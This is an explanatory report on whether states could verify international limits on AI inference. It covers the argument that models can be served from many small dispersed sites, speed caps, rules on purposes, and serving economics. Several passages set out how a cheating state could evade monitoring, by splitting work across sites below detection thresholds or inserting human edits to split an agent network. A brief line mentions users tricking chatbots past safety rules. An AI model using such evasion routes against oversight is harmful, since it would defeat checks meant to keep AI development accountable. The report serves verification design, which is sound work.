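# Dispersed AI inference and the verification of international limits

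## Training, inference and what a verifier can see

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, as happens when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent writes code. Most proposals for international limits on AI focus on training. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes so much equipment that other countries have a fair chance of noticing. An agreement could also limit inference, which raises the question of whether each state could check that the others were complying.

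That question has grown more pressing as developers have begun to improve results by using more computing power to run their models. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this shift may profoundly affect how governments can oversee AI. Ord thinks much depends on whether the extra inference serves outside users or feeds back into training inside the laboratory.

### From weights to an answer

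A model consists of its weights, often many billions of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer runs a batch of data through the model, calculates how each weight should change to improve the result, makes the changes and repeats this with the next batch. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) explains that in a conventional run all the machines work on a single version of the model and exchange updates at every step, so developers prefer to put them in one building. Inference uses the finished weights without changing them.

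Suppose a tenant in Nairobi uses a phone app to request a polite letter to the landlord about a leaking roof. The app sends the request over the internet to an inference provider, an organisation that runs models for others. The provider's software passes it to a replica, which is one loaded copy of the model on as many chips as its memory needs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes what happens on the chips. A short burst of heavy computation processes the request, and the replica then produces the letter one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It does this for many customers together, and the serving software adds new requests to the shared batch and drops finished ones at every step. A single replica does the whole job, and the tenant cannot tell whether its chips are in Kenya, Ireland or Virginia.

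Most of the chips are specialised AI chips, which a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations, whether training or inference. Because many types are in use, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, which Parshall puts at 989 trillion arithmetic operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 18 H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but with cooling and the rest of the server included, sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American households.

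MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification notes that most chips that run AI can also train it. A state that had promised to stop large training runs might therefore claim that its chips were only running inference, and the other parties would want proof. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists this claim first among its examples. It was published by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds equipment for such proofs and so has an interest in the demand for them. If an agreement limits inference, proof that the chips are only running inference is not enough to show compliance, and the verifier has to find out how much inference the state runs, or on which models.

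### Declaring, checking and cheating

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) defines verification as every means by which the states in an agreement can judge whether the others are keeping to it. Usually, a state first declares its facilities and what it does in them, and somebody else then checks the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) calls these two parties the Prover and the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The Prover tries to show that it complies, and the Verifier, which may be another government or an international body, tries to find out whether it does.

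A state's declaration can be false about the facilities it lists, or it can leave some out. Parshall uses the arms-control terms for these two problems, correctness and completeness. Correctness concerns declared sites, which the state has reported and opened to checks, so the Verifier at least knows where to look. Completeness requires evidence that no undeclared facilities exist. A limit on the total amount of inference in a country needs both kinds of evidence, because a state could report accurately on ten data centres and omit an eleventh.

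The check also has to work against a state that wants to cheat. Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, an actor that follows the rules only where breaking them might get it caught. Such an actor will look for the weakest point, so Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its least reliable check is. Excellent meters in every declared data centre achieve little if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

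Verification is meant to detect violations, deter states from attempting them and let compliant states show that they are complying. It can do all of this without certainty, which no regime achieves, and how much error to accept is a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The two governments chose their numbers according to how much doubt they would accept, not by technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year excluded underground tests, the one category that needed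 intrusive inspection.

Governments have not settled which AI rules they would want to verify, but the subject is no longer purely academic. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group including Chinese and Western scholars, examined how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each could check. An example of a concrete claim is "No undeclared site ran more than a set number of chips last month", whereas "We limit dangerous AI" is too vague to check. Even the concrete claim would require the Verifier to see a great deal.

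### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Frontier training is visible to a verifier mainly because of its size. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they note that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A single H100 at its rated speed would need about 32,000 years for a training run of 10^27 operations. Parshall calculates that a developer would need roughly 20,000 of them running without a break to finish within two years. The facility would draw an average of 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes, and the chips alone would fill at least 4,000 square metres of floor. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use electricity on that scale.

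A second clue is that power use in a training run rises and falls about once a second, because the chips pause to exchange updates. Inference has no such steady rhythm, since requests come and go and the batch changes at every step. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data to test whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the training rhythm at the level of a whole facility. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training runs, the method detected at least 96 percent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. These results have not yet been confirmed in a real data centre.

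The equipment also comes from few manufacturers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which argues for verification through computing hardware, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Unlike algorithms and data, chips are physical objects that can be counted and withheld.

A verifier therefore has several ways to see a large run:

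- **Chip records** lead from the factory to the buyer, and by the count that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.
- **Satellite images** show the cooling plant that a large data centre needs to get rid of its heat.
- **Power data** from electricity companies pick out a customer whose demand stays high day and night.
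- **Inspections** let outsiders count the chips in a building, install cameras and compare what they find with the declaration.
- **Whistleblowers** among the staff of a secret project can report it, provided the agreement gives them a safe channel and protection afterwards.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval and those that depend on rules about the hardware. Satellites are in the first group, which diplomats call national technical means, while inspectors need the state's permission to enter.

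Training is easier to detect than inference, but it may become harder to detect. A developer can split a run among several "islands" of chips, each with its own full copy of the model, that exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall finds that this adds little to the total computation unless the islands are many, short of memory and poorly connected. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run on 100,000 H100s divided among twenty data centres, each drawing about 6 megawatts, and think it likely that a state could hide sites of that size if it had the chips. The state would still have to gather 100,000 chips and keep them working together on one task for months. Someone who only wants to run an existing model may need far less.

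### The dispersion argument

This difference is the starting point of an argument against inference limits. It has five premises:

1. **Operators can serve a model from many separate small sites.** A replica answers requests alone, so a hundred replicas could stand in a hundred buildings without the fast links that conventional training needs.
2. **Capable models are available to run there.** Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and copies of other models could spread through theft or with a government's help.
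3. **Much capacity lies outside the largest providers.** The hyperscalers, the few companies that own the biggest cloud data centres, are easy to name, but smaller firms, universities, public bodies and private people own suitable chips as well.
4. **Nobody can monitor small, foreign and secret sites at acceptable cost.** Small sites are numerous and look like any other building, foreign ones may lie in states that never joined the agreement, and armed forces do not readily admit inspectors. The cost includes lost privacy and exposed secrets as well as money.
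5. **What escapes is enough to matter.** The name for it here is the residual: all the inference capacity that a monitoring scheme does not see, whether because the rules exempt it, because somebody hides it or because the scheme misses it by error. The premise is that dangerous uses would fit inside.

From these it follows, on this argument, that states could not verify a limit on inference.

The argument depends on every one of its premises. If useful models ran only on large, tightly linked clusters, a verifier could look for inference much as it looks for training. Small sites would be harmless if no capable model were available for them. If a handful of companies owned nearly all capacity, inspectors would have few owners to check, although a state that wanted to cheat could still try to move chips elsewhere. Even a large residual might be tolerable if nothing very dangerous fitted into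 it. What counts as "enough to matter" depends on what a government fears and how much doubt it accepts, so the last premise calls for a decision as well as a technical finding, and decisions of this kind divided Washington and Moscow in 1963.

Researchers who favour verification concede that some inference would be hard to check. Scher and Thiergart write that to check a rule about inference, a verifier must know of every running copy of the model and ensure that each is under the required oversight. They call this difficult, and they think it is likely infeasible to bring all the hardware under an authority when a model runs on consumer hardware. Their most promising remedy is to keep the weights inside a few guarded and closely monitored data centres, which helps only with models whose weights have not already got out. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use largely out of their scheme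 because checking it could mean intruding on private computers, and they acknowledge that frontier AI may be dangerous even when run at small scale. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer chips from their analysis.

Harack and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that states could verify rules on AI computations in data centres, covering both the development and the running of models, within a few years if they made a serious effort. They assume that the rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The disagreement is partly about reach, because a scheme that covers data centres need not cover a gaming computer in a bedroom or a server in a country outside the agreement. It is also partly about what the limit would forbid, since a cap on a country's total inference and a ban on running one particular model require different evidence. The discussion below therefore covers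 the kinds of limit first, then each premise in turn.

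## What an inference limit could limit

A government could limit inference by capping the total amount that a country or a company runs. It could instead cap how fast any one AI system may work, or forbid particular models or particular uses of them.

Suppose a state runs inference on 500,000 H100s in 300 buildings. If it has promised to stay below 400,000, it is in breach, whatever it uses the chips for. If it has accepted a cap on the speed of any single AI system, it complies as long as no system uses too many of the chips at once. If it has promised that nobody will use AI to design better AI, eight chips in one building may put it in breach, whatever the rest are doing. The verifier has to count chips in the first case, look for large systems in the second and examine what the chips are being used for in the third.

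### Counting a country's total

To check a total, a verifier needs to know the number and type of chips at every site, the hours they run and the share of those hours spent on inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that states can verify, now or in the near future, both the amount of computing and its division between training and inference, but this helps only at sites the verifier knows about.

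The others are harder to find, and knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Most frontier AI chips have known owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres locates only 15 percent of them. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing of owners would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, about 5 percent of the world's stock. If most of those chips were in one country that had promised to run no more than a million, its true total could be nearly twice the permitted one.

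One advantage of a total cap is that mistakes matter only in proportion to their size. A verifier who overlooks 2 percent of a country's capacity underestimates it by 2 percent, and negotiators can set the cap a little lower to allow for that. Dispersion makes the count more expensive and less precise, but an imprecise count may still satisfy a government that mainly fears a rival is running ten times as much inference as it admits.

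States could also limit the number of chips rather than their use. Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty lets the governing council limit the annual production of AI chips. This is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement, but a production limit would also cap the world's inference, and inspectors could check it at a small number of factories. It would take effect slowly, because chips already sold would keep working for years.

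A country's total inference is a poor guide to danger, though. One country might use a million chips for customer service while another uses a tenth as many to find weaknesses in its neighbours' computer networks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for checks between states that distrust each other, says that checking only aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, will probably not be enough.

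### Aguirre's speed cap

The clearest proposal to limit inference itself is a speed cap. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent superintelligence by capping both the computation that goes into an AI model and the rate at which the model runs. Providers would have to report any model that runs at more than 10^18 arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), and a hard cap, which governments could adjust later, would apply from 10^20 FLOP/s. At the H100's rated speed, these thresholds correspond to about 1,000 and 100,000 H100s.

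A treaty would have to specify which operations count, because newer chips work several times faster on shorter, less precise numbers, which are often good enough for inference. That probably explains why Aguirre equates the reporting line with only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, when it would take about 450 at 16-bit precision. The same problem arises for the training limits in MIRI's draft, which counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

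A system at the hard cap would be difficult to hide if it stood in one place. By the rule of thumb that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 100,000 H100s draw about 100 megawatts, and satellites reliably detect undisguised data centres above 10 megawatts. A system at the reporting line draws only about 1 megawatt, and its operator can cool it with the kind of equipment that hospitals and supermarkets use. Of the eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one other, *A Narrow Path*, sets a strict limit on speed. Its cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, corresponds to the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect.

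Small sites therefore undermine a speed cap less than they do a total cap. Under a speed cap, the verifier can ignore thousands of them, provided that each is a separate system.

### One system or a million?

Whether a group of AI agents exceeds an inference limit can depend on whether they count as one system or many. Suppose somebody rents computing power from many hosts and runs a million AI agents on one task, such as designing a better AI chip. Each agent uses the equivalent of one H100, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of the reporting line if each agent counts as a separate system, but if they all count as one system, the total is about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the hard cap.

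Aguirre evidently means to count them together, since the essay describes an AI system as "connected neural networks and other software", and an appendix explains how. What Aguirre calls the compute causal graph includes every computation that could have changed a given output, including those used to train the model and to prepare whatever it was given to read. If other AI models wrote some of that material, their computations count too, and so on back to a human being who made a significant change. The speed of the system is the computation added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them.

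Suppose the million agents send their results every hour to a coordinating agent, which reads them all and issues new instructions. Those instructions depend on an hour's work by every agent, so all of that computation is counted together, and the agents form one system running at 10^21 FLOP/s. They count as one system even though they are in different countries, and they still would if they reported only once a day. If the agents never saw one another's work and served a million unrelated customers, they would be a million systems.

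By the same reasoning, an ordinary chatbot provider with 200,000 H100s is within the cap, because its customers' conversations do not affect one another. Aguirre also suggests using the cluster's total speed as a shortcut for a model running at a steady rate. That would put the same provider over the cap. A verifier who can see only the hardware cannot tell which figure is right.

An operator might also be able to evade the definition. If a significant change by a human ends the trail, the operator could hire a few hundred people to edit the agents' reports before passing them on, and Aguirre does not define how much editing is significant. Applied strictly, the rule may also cover too much. Aguirre wants doubtful cases counted as connected, and many AI systems read web pages and code that other AI systems wrote, so a large part of the world's AI would count as one system.

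Aguirre's definition makes the million agents one system, but even with a perfect definition, somebody would have to notice that they are connected. Aguirre places the legal duties on those who create or host a model, and in this example each host sees a few agents running at a modest speed and has nothing to report. The proposed enforcement would not reveal the connection either. It relies on chips that need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working, with stricter checks for clusters with high-speed links that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s. Manufacturers could also give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. These measures restrict the size of a cluster. Agents that send one another written reports over the ordinary internet do not form a cluster, so the hardware controls would treat them as many small systems.

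Developers would have a reason to prefer the second answer. Aguirre would make them strictly liable (liable even without being at fault) for harm done by the most dangerous systems, but would exempt systems that stay well below the caps.

MIRI's draft defines chips as part of one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". The last test would include the million agents, but a verifier could apply it only after discovering that the agents share a task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that the meaning of a "distinct model" becomes unclear once developers combine several systems.

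Regulators also can't solve the problem by lowering the limit until it catches individual agents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning by the researcher Puri that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks by very small AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business use. A speed cap is fairly robust against dispersion as long as the dangerous system is a big cluster. If the system is made of scattered agents, the verifier needs evidence of what the agents are working on, the same evidence that a purpose rule requires.

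### Rules about models and purposes

Some rules of this third kind concern the model. Baker and colleagues give the example of states that want to verify that powerful models are widely used only after somebody has evaluated their risks to international security. Other rules concern how a model is used, such as a ban on using AI in research towards more capable AI. To check a rule about models, the verifier has to know which weights are running. That is not enough to check a rule about uses, because the same model on the same chips can write the Nairobi tenant's letter and then help write the training code for its own successor.

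*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers both. A limit might allow chips to run only models on an approved list. Drawing up the list would be difficult because nobody can reliably show that a model is incapable of something. It would also be difficult to prove to an outsider which model a chip is running. The closest precedent is the digital locks that publishers put on media and software, which have a poor record.

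Alternatively, automated classifiers could flag forbidden AI research by reading users' requests and the models' answers and tool use. Many AI companies already screen requests for other prohibited purposes, so adding AI research would be a small step. Scher thinks it would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything. Users might also disguise forbidden work as something innocent, just as people already trick chatbots into ignoring their safety rules.

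Both methods work only on chips the verifier already monitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) distinguishes three tasks: checking that declared work matches the operator's description, checking that this work complies with the rules, and preventing undeclared computing resources. Its proposed method provides evidence for the first two tasks but does not cover the third.

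That omission is serious for a purpose rule, because the harm from a missed site is no longer proportional to its size. A building with 0.01% of a country's chips could be doing all of the forbidden work. Scher similarly concludes that, because inference requires relatively few chips, screening can give high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters. Dispersion therefore weakens purpose rules more than it weakens either kind of cap. The verifier has to find nearly every site and then examine the work done there, and governments and companies are more likely to resist the second task.

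### A judgement from August 2025

MIRI tried to avoid most of this difficulty. Under its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, states would stop large-scale training but could keep running the models they already had, including the existing versions of ChatGPT. MIRI also accepts that people will keep using models whose weights are already public, because preventing this is not feasible. Article VII provides for continuous checks on declared chips, mainly to make sure they are not being used for training. The agreement's technical body could restrict the speed of chips or the links between them to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited work such as training, but the draft sets no ceiling on inference.

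In the notes to Article VII, MIRI considers it much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research that brings superintelligence closer. It says it is unclear how difficult monitoring inference would be. A verification gap this large was tolerable in the draft because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their work to advance superintelligence substantially. MIRI added that monitoring would become harder the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement, and might become impossible.

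The reason no longer holds at the end of 2026, because AI systems are doing a growing share of the leading developers' research. Scher, who helped write the draft, had already revised the assumption in June. Scher expects that by the time any agreement takes effect, AI will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research and perhaps all of it.

This changes what a verifier has to look for. As long as research depends on rare human experts, inspectors can interview them and encourage them to report secret projects. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of these experts. Once models can do their work, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the weights. Scher therefore considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem, since they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers that design them. However, close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer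 legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people.

MIRI anticipated this situation in its 2025 draft, which says that if a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, and that the additional controls would be more invasive. By that reasoning, an agreement signed now would need the purpose rule that the draft largely did without.

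How much a hidden project could achieve is less certain. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to test them. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much limited computing power holds research back. A shortage of chips might slow the project, but it would not make its inference easier to detect.

### What the proposals of 2026 would restrict

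Recent plans have mostly aimed to stop training and permit inference. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, every country declares its computing infrastructure and temporarily pauses new training runs, while existing models keep running. The pause would probably include checks that chips are doing only inference.

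The plan does restrict inference in other ways. A comment in the online discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* mentions a ban on open weights and a limit on how much inference providers may run without keeping records. The commenter thinks the plan would still work without the ban and with a much larger unrecorded share. *A system overview* comes closer to a purpose rule. The equipment it describes would record a data centre's network traffic so that a verifier could check, among other things, that the chips run only approved models and are not put to forbidden uses.

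These restrictions concern models, records and uses, whereas Aguirre's concerned speed. They suit the danger Scher describes, but a few undeclared chips can be enough to evade rules of this kind. The ban on open weights is best understood as a second line of defence. As Scher points out, automating forbidden research in secret requires a sufficiently capable model as well as unmonitored chips, and a state that cannot find all the chips may still be able to keep the weights from spreading.

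## Why serving a model needs no single large cluster

The dispersion argument starts from the premise that operators can serve a model from many small, separate sites. Companies that run models have published enough about their systems to test that premise.

### From prompt to letter

Before a replica can answer requests, the operator copies the model's weights from disk into the chips' memory. This takes a while, but it happens only once for each version of the model, and the weights stay in memory between requests.

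In the first stage, called prefill, the replica processes the Nairobi tenant's whole request in a single pass. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that prefill keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy because they can work on every token of the prompt at once. The pass produces the first token of the letter and intermediate results for each token of the prompt. The replica stores these results in a cache so that it does not have to recalculate them.

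In the second stage, decoding, each new token takes another pass through the model, so a letter of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes. They have to run one after another because each depends on the token before. In each pass, the replica reads the earlier tokens' results from the cache and adds the new token's results. When the letter is finished, the software can delete the cache or save it in case the tenant asks for a change.

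None of these steps requires anything from another replica. If a student in Lagos asks for help with an essay at the same moment, the request can go to a different replica with its own cache. This is request-level parallelism, and Tong and colleagues note that the replicas exchange no data while they work on the answers. To serve twice as many people, an operator can load the model onto a second set of chips, in the next rack or on another continent. The replicas share only the software that assigns requests to them.

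### What fits in one server

A site must be able to hold at least one replica of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 500 gigabytes (GB) if each is stored in 4 bits (half a byte). A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of chip memory, 80 GB on each chip, which leaves about 140 GB for the cache and working space.

How many users that serves depends on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cache of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, takes about 70 kilobytes (KB) per token, while that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 516 KB. With a cache as compact as DeepSeek's, the server has room for two million tokens, or 400 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, compared with about 54 such conversations with a cache like Llama's.

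Precision matters just as much, because at 16 bits per parameter the same model would need two terabytes of memory and therefore four servers. But operators do run very large models on single servers. The default configuration in *DeepSeek R1*, a guide from the developers of the widely used serving program vLLM, puts a model of 671 billion parameters on one server of eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Eight H100s and their cooling draw about 13 kilowatts.

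### Text is small and gradients are large

A site also needs a connection to its users. Scher and Thiergart assume 17 bits per token, enough to identify any entry in a vocabulary of 128,000. At that size, sending a thousand tokens a second takes about 2 KB a second, which a poor mobile connection can carry.

In conventional training, machines exchange updates called gradients, which contain a number for every weight in the model. For a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits per number, one exchange is two terabytes in each direction. This would take nearly two days over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and a training run involves many thousands of exchanges.

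For Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s, Scher and Thiergart find that training requires 131 GB of traffic a second in each direction and inference requires at most 85 KB a second, a ratio of about 1.5 million to one. The inference figure is rough because they scaled it up from a test on sixteen chips, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses Google's total traffic to get a figure of the same order, about 20 KB a second for a rack with the capacity of 100 H100s.

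The gap is narrower for training methods designed to reduce communication. If developers compress the gradients a hundredfold and exchange them a hundredth as often, Scher and Thiergart's ratio falls to about 150 to one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds that inference makes up most of the work in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer trains it on the attempts that went well. A developer could therefore use dispersed inference capacity for some training too, by generating the attempts at scattered sites and calculating the new weights at a much smaller central one.

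The model is the only large piece of data that inference requires. Sending a 500 GB model over the same home connection takes about eleven hours, and someone could also carry it to the site on a portable drive.

### How many tokens a chip produces

The output of a small site depends on how much arithmetic each token takes. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) puts this at about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter involved. Most of today's largest models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so a token takes about 74 billion operations. An H100 running at its rated 16-bit speed would generate about 13,400 tokens a second.

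Real chips produce much less than that figure. The vLLM project measured 2,200 tokens a second per H200 for DeepSeek's model in December 2025, about a sixth as many, although an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s in which each chip either generated about 2,800 tokens a second or processed about 6,500 prompt tokens a second. The actual shortfall is larger, because DeepSeek's models do most of their arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chips are twice as fast as at 16 bits.

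Generation falls further short of the chips' arithmetic capacity than prefill does because of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory. In every pass, the chips have to read all the parameters used, which come to 37 GB for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, reports in *InferenceX Articles* (2026) that a server of eight H200s can read 38.4 terabytes a second. That allows about a thousand passes a second, so with a single user the server could generate at most about a thousand tokens a second, while its arithmetic units could handle more than 100,000.

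The remedy is batching. The chips read the weights once and use them for the next token of many users, so the reading costs each user less. Erdil derives the best batch size by finding the point where reading and arithmetic take equally long:

best batch = (bytes per parameter × operations per second) ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

For an H200 this gives about 200 users. A larger batch makes everybody wait longer without further lowering the cost per token, so Erdil concludes that an operator should send additional requests to another copy of the model. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, increasing the batch size therefore stops saving money at a few hundred simultaneous users per copy.

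### Why providers build bigger than they must

A mixture-of-experts model needs far more simultaneous users than a dense model to run efficiently. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different users' tokens go to different experts, so a larger batch also means more weights to read. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, or one in 32. For each expert to receive 200 tokens at a time, about 6,400 people must be using the model at once. If each has a conversation of 5,000 tokens, their caches alone fill more than two terabytes, so the operator needs dozens of chips to hold them.

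DeepSeek described its solution in 2025, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the account. The company spreads the experts over many chips, so each chip holds only a few and receives tokens from thousands of users. Groups of four servers (32 chips) process the prompts, and separate groups of eighteen servers (144 chips) generate the answers, so each group can use the batch size and layout that suit its task.

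Separating the two groups means the cache has to move from one to the other. For a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the cache is about 350 megabytes. A fast data-centre link carries that in 7 milliseconds, but a home connection would take almost half a minute, so the two groups should be in the same building or close to it. Saved caches also give an established service an advantage. DeepSeek did not have to reprocess 56 percent of its incoming tokens because they were already in caches on disk, typically because a conversation was continuing or many requests began with the same text.

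Over 24 hours in late February 2025, the company's V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. They ran on an average of 227 servers, with a peak of 278. The servers used Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Dividing the daily traffic by the account's figures for average server speed at each stage gives about 95 servers for prompts and 131 for answers, which add up to almost exactly the reported average.

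About seven generating groups and two dozen prompt groups served all of DeepSeek's users. The company could have placed them in seven towns, with roughly 250 chips in each. If an H800 draws as much power as an H100, each site would have used about 0.4 megawatts and the entire service 3.6 megawatts at its peak, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect an undisguised data centre. A single home connection of 100 megabits a second could have carried all the text that DeepSeek's models generated that day.

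Newer equipment increases the benefit of linking chips closely. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 chips fast enough for them to share a model's experts with little delay. SemiAnalysis tested it with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The rack's best result was 12,587 tokens a second per chip, against 4,021 for a single server of eight same-generation B200s. Not all of that threefold gain comes from the rack's size, because in the best result the chips generated tokens in groups of only eight, and the rack ran different serving software.

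How much money the rack saves varies with the speed the provider offers. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, the rack saved the most when each user received 125 tokens a second. At that speed, a token cost 3.87 times as much on B200 servers as on the rack. But at one operating point in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, the rack is only 9 percent cheaper. In NVIDIA's own tests, spreading the experts over 32 chips instead of 8 raised output per chip by up to 1.8 times.

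### The smallest site and the cheapest site

The smallest site that can serve a model is much smaller than the site with the lowest cost per token, and even the lowest-cost site is small compared with those used for frontier training. SemiAnalysis puts the power draw of a GB200 rack at 1.87 kilowatts per chip, everything included. That is about 135 kilowatts for the rack, roughly the demand of a hundred American homes.

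| Site | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| One server of H100s, enough for a trillion parameters at 4 bits | 8 | 13 kW |
| One GB200 rack | 72 | 135 kW |
| One of DeepSeek's generating groups in 2025 | 144 | 230 kW |
| All of DeepSeek's service at its peak in February 2025 | 2,224 | 3,600 kW |
| Smallest undisguised site that satellites reliably detect | | 10,000 kW |

For a single user, the site can be smaller still. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete DeepSeek-V3 runs at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics chip. DeepSeek's own customers received 20 to 22 tokens a second at the time, but the company's chips served thousands of people at that speed rather than one. These speeds do not show whether the models that fit on such machines are good enough to worry about.

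A company that sells tokens can't ignore the cost difference, since a competitor with racks could charge a third as much, but a government that wants to hide its inference might accept it. In these tests the penalty for using separate servers ranged from almost nothing to a factor of four, so a thousand hidden B200s in 125 separate buildings might do only as much work as 250 or 300 in racks. A verifier who estimates the output of hidden chips from the performance of the best data centres will therefore tend to overestimate it.

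Small sites may also waste capacity when demand falls. DeepSeek moved chips from inference to research and training at night, which is easier for an owner with many uses for them. But AI agents working through a queue of tasks create steady demand day and night, so the covert projects that worry governments would waste less capacity than an ordinary chatbot business.

### Long prompts, agent teams and very large models

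The calculations so far assumed conversations of a few thousand tokens. Coding agents use far more, because they keep rereading the files they work on and the record of their earlier steps. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from real coding sessions in which the median input is 140,000 tokens. Even with a cache as compact as DeepSeek's, such a session takes nearly 10 GB, so the 140 GB left over on the server of eight H100s would hold only 14 sessions, or one with a cache like Llama's.

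Long inputs therefore reduce the number of users a server can handle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. An operator with longer requests needs more replicas, but the replicas can still be in separate places.

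An agent must either return to the server that holds its cache or do without it. Moving a 10 GB cache to another site over a home connection would take 13 minutes. The operator could instead resend the text, which is only about 300 KB, and have the new server process it again. Processing would take about three seconds at the speed LMSYS measured for short prompts, and somewhat longer for a prompt of this length. A network of small sites can therefore move agents between sites without sharing caches, though it has to process some text again.

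Large teams of agents are a harder case because their work is connected. In the earlier example, a million agents send hourly reports to a coordinator. If each report has 1,000 tokens, the coordinator receives about two gigabytes an hour, or 5 megabits a second, which is less than many households use to watch television. Processing those billion tokens an hour is more demanding and would occupy five or six servers at LMSYS's speed. No current model can take in that much at once, so the team would need several layers of coordinators.

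Distance hardly slows such a team of agents. At DeepSeek's 2025 speed, an agent needs about 48 seconds to write a 1,000-token report, and sending it across an ocean takes a fraction of a second. The internet is enough for exchanging text, but the agents would need better connections if they exchanged large data sets or new versions of the weights.

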